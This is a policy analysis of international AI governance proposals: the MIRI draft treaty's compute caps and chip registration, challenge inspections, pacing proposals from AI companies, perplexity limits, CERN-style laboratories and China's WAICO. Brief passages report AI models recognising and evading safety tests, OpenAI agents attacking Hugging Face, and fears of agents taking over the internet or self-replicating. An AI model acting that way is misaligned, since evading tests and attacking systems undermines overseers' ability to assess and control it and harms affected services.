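Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, citing the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement, the problem of monitoring software, the speed of AI development, the role of companies and the lack of agreement about the risks. Many conclude that no single institution is a suitable template. AI may instead develop a regime complex, in which several overlapping bodies govern different aspects of AI and none has overall authority.

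Some of the reviewed work is more hopeful about verification. Hatz cites a 2023 study in which Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control and argued that the difficulties of verification could be reduced to a level states have handled before. This would require inspectors to focus on chips and governments to prepare the methods and institutions early.

Hatz's main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and arms races, and examples of failed approaches to avoid, such as plans that seemed to lock in one country's lead. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving an international body control of atomic energy.

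That is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it offers little support for the agency OpenAI's founders proposed. Hatz's choice of works may also favour the analogy. Hatz included only research that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and left out work that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case closely. Some of the strongest criticism of the IAEA model appeared in magazines and newspapers, which Hatz mentions but did not review systematically.

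## Treaties that would limit how far AI is developed

The most drastic rule proposed for an inspection agency to enforce is a worldwide ban on training AI beyond a certain size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained an early draft, which borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a longer draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would stop developers everywhere from advancing towards superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

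The drafters consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction reason enough for a treaty limiting AI development. They admit that the political will to adopt it does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building between states.

### Limits on training and chips

Parties would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Regulators could not apply that definition before a model existed, because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The draft therefore limits the computing power used in training, which developers can estimate in advance.

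| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Report in advance, inspectors' approval, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Ban |

For a training run in the monitored band, a developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. They could also grant exceptions, even for runs large enough to be banned, for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

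These limits are low. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Trager and colleagues had proposed the same figure, but only as the point at which a developer would need a licence. People could keep using existing models, partly because nobody can recall published weights. Treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, obliged naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

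Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had overseen its destruction. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

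The coalition of member states would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. The coalition could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a stockpile, leave the agreement and race ahead.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

A simple formula connects the limit on chips with the limit on training:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

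An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10^15, so they would need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to perform 10^24 operations. The drafters estimate two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed. Under either set of assumptions, someone with a small unregistered cluster would need years to break the ban.

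A training run finishes much sooner with more chips. Completing a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, while a run of 10^24, the limit, takes about 290. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A developer would therefore struggle to hide a run a hundred times over the limit, but might well hide one that only just exceeded it.

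### Better algorithms and the ban on research

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10^24 operations when the agreement begins, using the slower speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per chip.

| Years later | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
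|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 22 days |

After four years, a cluster too small to require registration could do in about three weeks what the treaty originally banned. If the coalition kept lowering its thresholds to match, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

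Progress can also come in jumps from a single idea. According to research the drafters cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of normal progress.

The MIRI draft would ban large training runs, as well as research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. It would not restrict specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars. The drafters acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that capability comes from both computing power and algorithms, so developers could keep advancing through one if only the other were limited. Historical figures support this argument. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, the computing used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion-fold in 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. A cap would end that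 growth, but the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms would continue.

Enforcing the research ban would be the hardest part. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar techniques in the training runs they monitored. But an algorithm can start as a few pages of notes, and a government that wanted the research to continue in secret would be unlikely to encourage its researchers to report it.

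### The coalition and the states outside it

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general appointed for four years. In an emergency, the director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

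Countries that stayed out of the coalition would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent computing power in member countries, where the coalition would monitor its use, although the proposal leaves open ending these rentals too. The right to own advanced chips is the main reward for joining. If rewards were not enough, members could turn to sanctions.

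Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a state party. The drafters propose an arrangement for chips similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under its present status, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

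### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent

The draft takes its "challenge inspections" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. One state can request such an inspection when it suspects another of cheating. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also inspects commercial chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Parties may not sell the most dangerous ingredients to countries outside the treaty.

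Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The agency's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The state can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or locking away papers, but it must make a reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

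In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that the last stockpile declared under the convention, in the United States, had been destroyed. Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the convention in 2013. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared that it would face a request in return or that inspectors would find nothing.

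The MIRI draft could be weaker than the convention on challenge inspections. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, while the draft requires the Executive Council to approve it by consensus. This appears to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. The drafters also expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. That is realistic, but smaller members without spy satellites would have to trust much of what the two countries report.

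The politics were also easier in 1993. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which were of limited use to countries with nuclear weapons. By contrast, the United States and China both regard advanced AI as essential.

### Waiting for a warning

A conditional treaty would let development continue until tests revealed a serious danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a version in which national AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as the technology changed. Developers above the threshold would submit their models to testing, and auditors would examine the developers' security, risk management and safety culture. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable.

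A treaty that limited AI development only after tests proved it dangerous would sacrifice much less than a ban if the danger never appeared, and governments could accept it without first agreeing on how likely extinction is. But the treaty would depend entirely on the tests, and some models can recognise and evade them, so the proof needed to trigger the limits might never be found.

The MIRI agreement adds that a pause must come before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it, which is far more intrusive than controlling the few who can train one. This is a good reason for a conditional treaty to set its trigger well short of catastrophe, but less clearly a reason to ban training today, especially as both plans would begin by building the same registers, tests and inspections.

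### Red lines by the end of 2026

Some campaigners would rather ban particular dangers than limit the size of AI systems. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviors to ban and how to enforce the bans. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, announced the call at the General Assembly.

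Governments are going to miss the deadline. By 5 December 2026 they had neither agreed on red lines nor begun to negotiate them. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The risk management framework that Guterres wants has a later deadline, a year from November (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

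A narrower agreement may still be possible. Governments can ban a use of AI without measuring how capable a model is, and the EU has already done so for practices such as social scoring. A ban on self-replication is harder to enforce because someone has to test models for it before release.

### What AI companies proposed in autumn 2026

The most influential requests to slow down in 2026 came from the companies building the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

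Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some bank supervisors have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second would need government support, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had abandoned its own promise to pause, arguing that less careful rivals would overtake it. The new plan addresses that problem because rivals would be asked to slow down too.

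In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wants to keep American export controls on China, whereas the MIRI draft would make China a joint enforcer with a presumption that it can buy chips.

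On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

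### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For each word in a test passage, the model assigns a probability p to the word that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the passage, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

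A limit on perplexity has the advantage over a compute limit that more efficient training doesn't make it easier to evade. If a developer finds a way to reach the same perplexity with a third of the compute, a compute limit becomes easier to evade, but a perplexity limit still applies at the same score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason.

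Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three problems with perplexity. First, it misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Second, it is easy to game. Third, limiting it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the limit would have no effect.

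Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of capabilities still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could well be smaller, because companies would move staff and chips to the stages of training the cap did not cover.

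A perplexity limit might therefore work, but only alongside other measures. Someone outside the company would also have to run the test on the real model, which Amodei's embedded evaluators could do.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. His fears may be sincere, but a company in the lead has less to lose from a slowdown. Governments would have good reason to set the limits themselves, even if they used the companies' measurements.

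### Developers who do not sign

The drafters estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years. Amodei opposes a halt partly because an authoritarian state could then build powerful AI first. The drafters propose to address this by including China from the beginning and relying on the two countries' combined influence to bring in nearly everyone else. This approach is reasonable for most countries, because they import their chips.

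A member that decides to leave is a greater danger, because the draft lets countries keep their data centres. With 100,000 H100s, a country could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, leaving other members little time to do more than threaten it. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. The drafters chose to keep the chips and are optimistic that strong monitoring and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

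### Force as a last resort

The draft provides for "protective actions" against a country that persists in dangerous work. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The drafters see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where they are easier to disable, and believe that members could shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby. They also include a process for settling disputes, to avoid unnecessary attacks.

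A credible threat of attack might deter a small country. It seems unlikely to deter the United States or China, the countries most able to build what the treaty forbids, because attacking either could start a nuclear war. The threat could also give governments a reason to keep some data centres off the register, if they expect registered ones to become targets.

### Lost benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is even partly right, a halt lasting decades would lead to many preventable deaths. The drafters accept that their plan gives up valuable uses of AI and would hurt industry and financial markets, but they say people could keep using existing models and specialised medical systems could receive exemptions.

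These provisions would save some of the benefits but not all. A hospital could keep its current model, but the developer would need an exemption to train it further with more than 10^23 operations. The general-purpose models that Amodei has in mind are also the ones the draft is most intended to stop. The strength of the objection depends on how likely a catastrophe is, because a serious chance of extinction would justify almost any delay, while a negligible chance would justify very few.

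### Two governments with a veto

Under the draft, a university in Brazil or India that wanted to train a model with slightly more than 10^22 operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s can do that much work in about a week. The rule would confirm the fear many governments at the UN already have that rich countries will keep AI from them.

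The drafters concede that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might end up in control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman instead say that competition helps prevent such a concentration of power. Competition spreads power among companies as long as none pulls far ahead, but it also gives each a reason to hurry. Someone who accepts the drafters' comparison could still want more countries on the council, which the draft allows.

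### Acting too early or too late

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning could be used against pausing now, since researchers might learn still more from next year's models.

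The drafters see no safe way to delay limits until the last moment. Chips keep spreading, governments may start to build secret data centres, and a sudden advance in algorithms could make the thresholds useless. They also reject a short pause in which AI works out how to make AI safe, because a system capable enough to solve that problem may be too capable to trust. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would plan for a longer one because governments can always end it early.

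The plan may be going out of date faster than its drafters expected. They based its thresholds on the algorithms of mid-2025 and assumed that people do the research. If AI now does a growing share of that work, as Amodei reports, a company could break the research ban using models that the draft allows it to keep running. The drafters foresaw that AI capable of research would force governments to control the running of models as well as their training, but the current draft does not include such controls.

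## A joint laboratory modelled on CERN

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop most work on frontier AI, whereas a joint laboratory would let governments continue some of that work together. Its proponents usually take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. But "CERN for AI" can mean a public research centre that gives scientists computing power, a shared laboratory for safety research, or a single international project with the sole right to build the most advanced systems.

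### How CERN works

European governments founded CERN because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) entered into force on 29 September 1954. Each member state has one vote on the council that runs the laboratory, however much it pays. The council decides most questions by simple majority but needs two-thirds of the votes to approve the budget. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

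Each member state's contribution depends mainly on its national income. The 25 members' contributions for 2026 total 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN. Germany's share is 20.4 per cent and Estonia's is 0.17 per cent.

Two other rules that matter for AI bar CERN from work for military purposes and require it to publish its results or make them generally available. Governments could accept both rules because they had limited CERN to fundamental research, mainly on high-energy particles, that had little direct use in weapons or industry. Even so, the convention lets a member withhold information if sharing it would harm that member's security.

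### European plans for shared computing

Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while she was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. That promise led to the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which launched in November 2025. RAISE links existing research centres and has no laboratory of its own. Its first grants include funding for AI models for materials science, laboratory automation and a network for doctoral students.

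Researchers at the launch liked the idea but were less keen on its scale. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on AI, told Science|Business (2025) that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Some of the money may not reach projects until 2028 or 2029, because the EU's research programme awards grants slowly. RAISE was still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The Commission plans to develop it further under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

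The EU is putting much more money into hardware. In July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build "AI gigafactories", or very large data centres. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that the winning companies will build and run the sites, while the EU's supercomputing body and several governments buy computing time on them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. But it adds that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion.

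On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. The laboratory will work on frontier models, partly to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese suppliers.

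| Programme | What it provides | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | Grants and links between existing institutes | €107 million in initial grant calls | Pilot phase in August 2026 |
| AI gigafactories | Computing power for companies and scientists | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private | Bidding closed on 12 November 2026; awards expected by early 2027 |
| EFAI | A non-profit frontier research laboratory | €800 million in private pledges over five years, plus public computing time | Due to start in the second quarter of 2027 |

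Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts EFAI's initial funding at more than €1 billion, which may include the public computing time. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) gives the €800 million figure, or €160 million a year, about an eighth of what CERN's members pay.

EFAI is closer to CERN than RAISE is, because several governments are founding a new laboratory together. Unlike CERN, it is also meant to give its founders an industrial advantage over other countries. A Kenyan or Brazilian scientist would gain from it only if the founders chose to share.

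### A shared laboratory for safety research

The second version would study how to make AI safer and leave building frontier models to others. It resembles the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023. Chatham House names several supporters of a CERN-like institution, including the researcher Gary Marcus and Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute. They argue that companies have too little commercial reason to produce things everyone could use, such as robustness tests or data for detecting bias.

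The laboratory could have a council like CERN's, in which each member state has one vote. It would need its own data centre, stable funding, and access to companies' best models and their training data. With that access, it could compare models from rival companies under the same conditions, which no single company can do.

The weak point is access to frontier models, because a laboratory that builds none depends on the companies that do. These companies have promised some researchers access for safety testing, but the promises are voluntary. Even if companies publish their safety findings, outsiders learn of them late, and good researchers may not want to work on older models. Chatham House also sees a risk that the companies would come to dominate an institution that relied on them. A law requiring disclosure, like the ones aerospace companies already face, would help more than a larger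 budget.

A joint laboratory could begin some useful work without the latest models. Chatham House gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. But a laboratory cannot discover every harm, because some appear only after a hospital or employer starts to use a system. Deciding which risks are acceptable is also partly a question of values.

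Nobody has built this laboratory, and no government has estimated its cost. National AI safety institutes do some of the work it would do and cooperate with one another, but each answers to its own government.

### One laboratory with the sole right to build

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed giving one international institution a monopoly on building advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Everyone else would have to stop training models above a compute threshold, which would require a treaty ban of the kind discussed in the previous section. *Taking control* (2023) recommended the same consortium to governments, along with a global cap on computing power.

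The paper suggests a threshold of 10^24 operations for training a model. Training GPT-4 had already taken about 20 times as many, so the rule would have stopped companies from training models like those they were already selling. Cloud providers would block training runs above the threshold, and member states would monitor one another. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

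Inside the laboratory, researchers would first try to match models about as capable as GPT-4, using designs that they could prove safe and whose limits they understood. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence so far for such designs, which would probably perform worse than ordinary models for the same money. A monopoly is supposed to make that acceptable, since no competitor could win customers with a cheaper and less safe product.

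Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. All states could join the moratorium, but only selected researchers would see the most sensitive work. A neutral country such as Singapore might host the laboratory.

Hausenloy and colleagues expected the consortium to grow out of national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries. They specified no budget or voting rules and explicitly set aside the question of whether governments would agree. More than three years later, no such consortium exists, and the companies it would have stopped have trained far larger models.

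### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for an exclusive laboratory is a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control. That January the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to do it. Advisers to the US State Department, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would fail, because a plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. They recommended an international authority that would control uranium supplies and run the dangerous plants itself. Individual countries could still carry out safer activities, such as research with small reactors.

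International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. Inspectors who found a national enrichment plant would not have had to prove its purpose, because no country would have been allowed to have one. The consortium would simplify inspections in the same way, since any very large training run outside the laboratory would break the rules, whatever it was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to block them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

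Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the controls.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. It would have had to open its territory to uranium surveys and give up its own programme while the United States still had the only bombs. Even after the United States destroyed those bombs, its scientists would have known how to make more. The Soviet Union's opponents had a majority in the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on penalties. Soviet leaders also objected to foreign officials inspecting and managing part of their economy. Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb.

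The commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether other terms could have succeeded or the two governments distrusted each other too much for any deal.

An exclusive AI laboratory would face the same argument about who gives something up first. If American companies kept their models until the laboratory was running, China would have the same reason to refuse that Stalin had. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the United States and its partners stop first, which answers that objection but asks the leading country to risk its lead before anyone else has promised anything. The veto may be less of a problem because their plan relies on export controls on chips, which members could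 impose without the Security Council, though these would do little against a country that can make its own chips.

### Valuable and dangerous research

CERN could include countries that distrusted each other because particle physics gave none of them a military or industrial advantage, whereas frontier AI might provide both. Belfield considers this a serious flaw in the comparison and concludes that a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable.

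A laboratory could try to follow CERN by choosing subjects with little military value. Safety research seems suitable, although some of it would also make AI more powerful. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues want researchers to find ways of getting the same ability from smaller models, because people cannot see how large models work. Those methods could also make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before releasing it, even to scientists from member states.

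That would mean giving up CERN's rule on publication. The consortium's computers would have no connection to the internet, its scientists would work in separate groups, and anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Under the strictest government security, Belfield writes, staff work in windowless rooms without personal devices, answer questions about their finances and private lives, and sometimes need permission to travel to a conference. Many AI researchers would refuse to work under these conditions.

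Belfield reported that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, so none could be confident of stopping criminal gangs, let alone a hostile state. A single site would be easier to guard than several companies' offices, though a successful thief would get everything at once.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and several other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

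### Power in one place

Belfield estimates that moving all frontier training into a joint project would reduce the number of projects from perhaps four to one. Whoever controlled the only remaining laboratory would have enormous power. Researchers with an unpopular idea would have nowhere else to try it, and a mistake in the laboratory's approach would affect every frontier model.

CERN guards against concentrated power by giving each member state, whether Germany or Estonia, one vote on its council. Chatham House thinks this protects CERN from capture by any single state or company. But countries accept equal votes more easily on accelerators than on AI. The United States would be unlikely to let a majority of smaller countries decide what its most valuable industry may build.

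Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction. This would preserve some variety, but there would be more sites to guard. The better reply to concerns about a monopoly is that the cost of training is already concentrating power. If only a few companies can afford to train the best models, the alternative to a public monopoly is those few companies rather than an open market. Citizens could at least vote out some of the governments in charge of a public monopoly.

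### Public budgets and company spending

In February 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, including AI data centres and chips. This is more than a hundred times what CERN's members together pay for the laboratory each year.

Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Europe's planned gigafactories would have 600,000 chips between them, which would still fall well short even though newer chips do more work each. If CERN's members split a $100 billion project according to their present shares of its budget, Germany would owe about $20 billion and Estonia about $168 million.

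The spending gap is most damaging to a public laboratory that tries to compete at the frontier, as EFAI apparently intends to. A centre that helps biologists and climate scientists use AI does not have to match Amazon's spending, and neither does a laboratory that tests other people's models. An exclusive laboratory would have no competitors to outspend, but governments would have to deal with the companies whose business they had ended.

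Governments could fund the laboratory in stages. CERN built its accelerators one after another, deciding each time whether a larger one was worth paying for. A computing centre is even easier to expand, because its owners can keep adding chips.

### A smaller allied project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies as an alternative to a global laboratory. His model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which an American company builds with help and money from several allied countries. These countries are divided into three tiers, and those that pay more get more of the technology and earlier delivery. Belfield puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion, so governments have already shared a military project of roughly the size that frontier AI may need. The F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.

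The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States and train one frontier model as a trial. If the trial went well, the partnership would repeat the process with better chips every year or two. Licensed companies or agencies in each member country could then adapt the model and offer it to users. Eventually chipmakers might sell their best chips first, or exclusively, to the partnership. Private developers would then either join or use older chips, which could produce something close to the consortium's monopoly without a legal ban.

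Belfield ranks the partnership against private companies and a project run by one government:

| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied partnership | One government | Private companies |
| Security against theft | One government | Allied partnership | Private companies |
| Avoiding races, keeping the peace and preventing misuse | Allied partnership | Private companies | One government |
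| Feasibility | Private companies | One government | Allied partnership |

These are one researcher's judgements. The high rank for safety is reasonable if the partnership leads by a wide margin, since it could then take its time over testing. The ranks for peace are harder to accept, because China would see its main competitors pooling their resources and keeping the best chips from it. Belfield himself expects China to object and perhaps to feel threatened. He argues, however, that the United States could not easily plan a surprise attack if it had to persuade allies and companies first, and that the partnership could show rivals its risk assessments.

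US allies have bargaining power. The Netherlands makes essential machines for chip factories, Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and Britain and Canada have many researchers. If the United States excluded them, they could in theory build their own laboratory. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Belfield thought this could be the start of such a laboratory, but EFAI has raised about a hundredth of that amount.

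No allied partnership of this kind existed by December 2026. If governments created one, Belfield expects the United States would consult its partners but make the final decisions itself. An ally that disagreed could withdraw, but the data centre it had helped pay for would still be in the United States.

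## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has persuaded dozens of governments to sign an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state may ask to join. The agreement is close to entering into force. It would create a permanent organisation with a budget and a headquarters in Shanghai, but no power to inspect data centres or limit what companies train. Belfield's allied partnership, which would share AI among countries close to the United States, is still only a proposal.

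### From proposal to signature

In 2023 President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for respecting each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI and treating the technology as a public good. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, traces the new organisation to those two principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

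Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. China was then offering training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Earlier that week, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

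Xi raised the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). President Trump did not attend the leaders' meeting, which made it easier for Xi to present China as the champion of international cooperation on AI.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, along with representatives of 28 other countries. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month. In November China's foreign ministry said there were 38 founding members but did not list them.

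### Who signed and who stayed away

SESEC names 37 of the signatories:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
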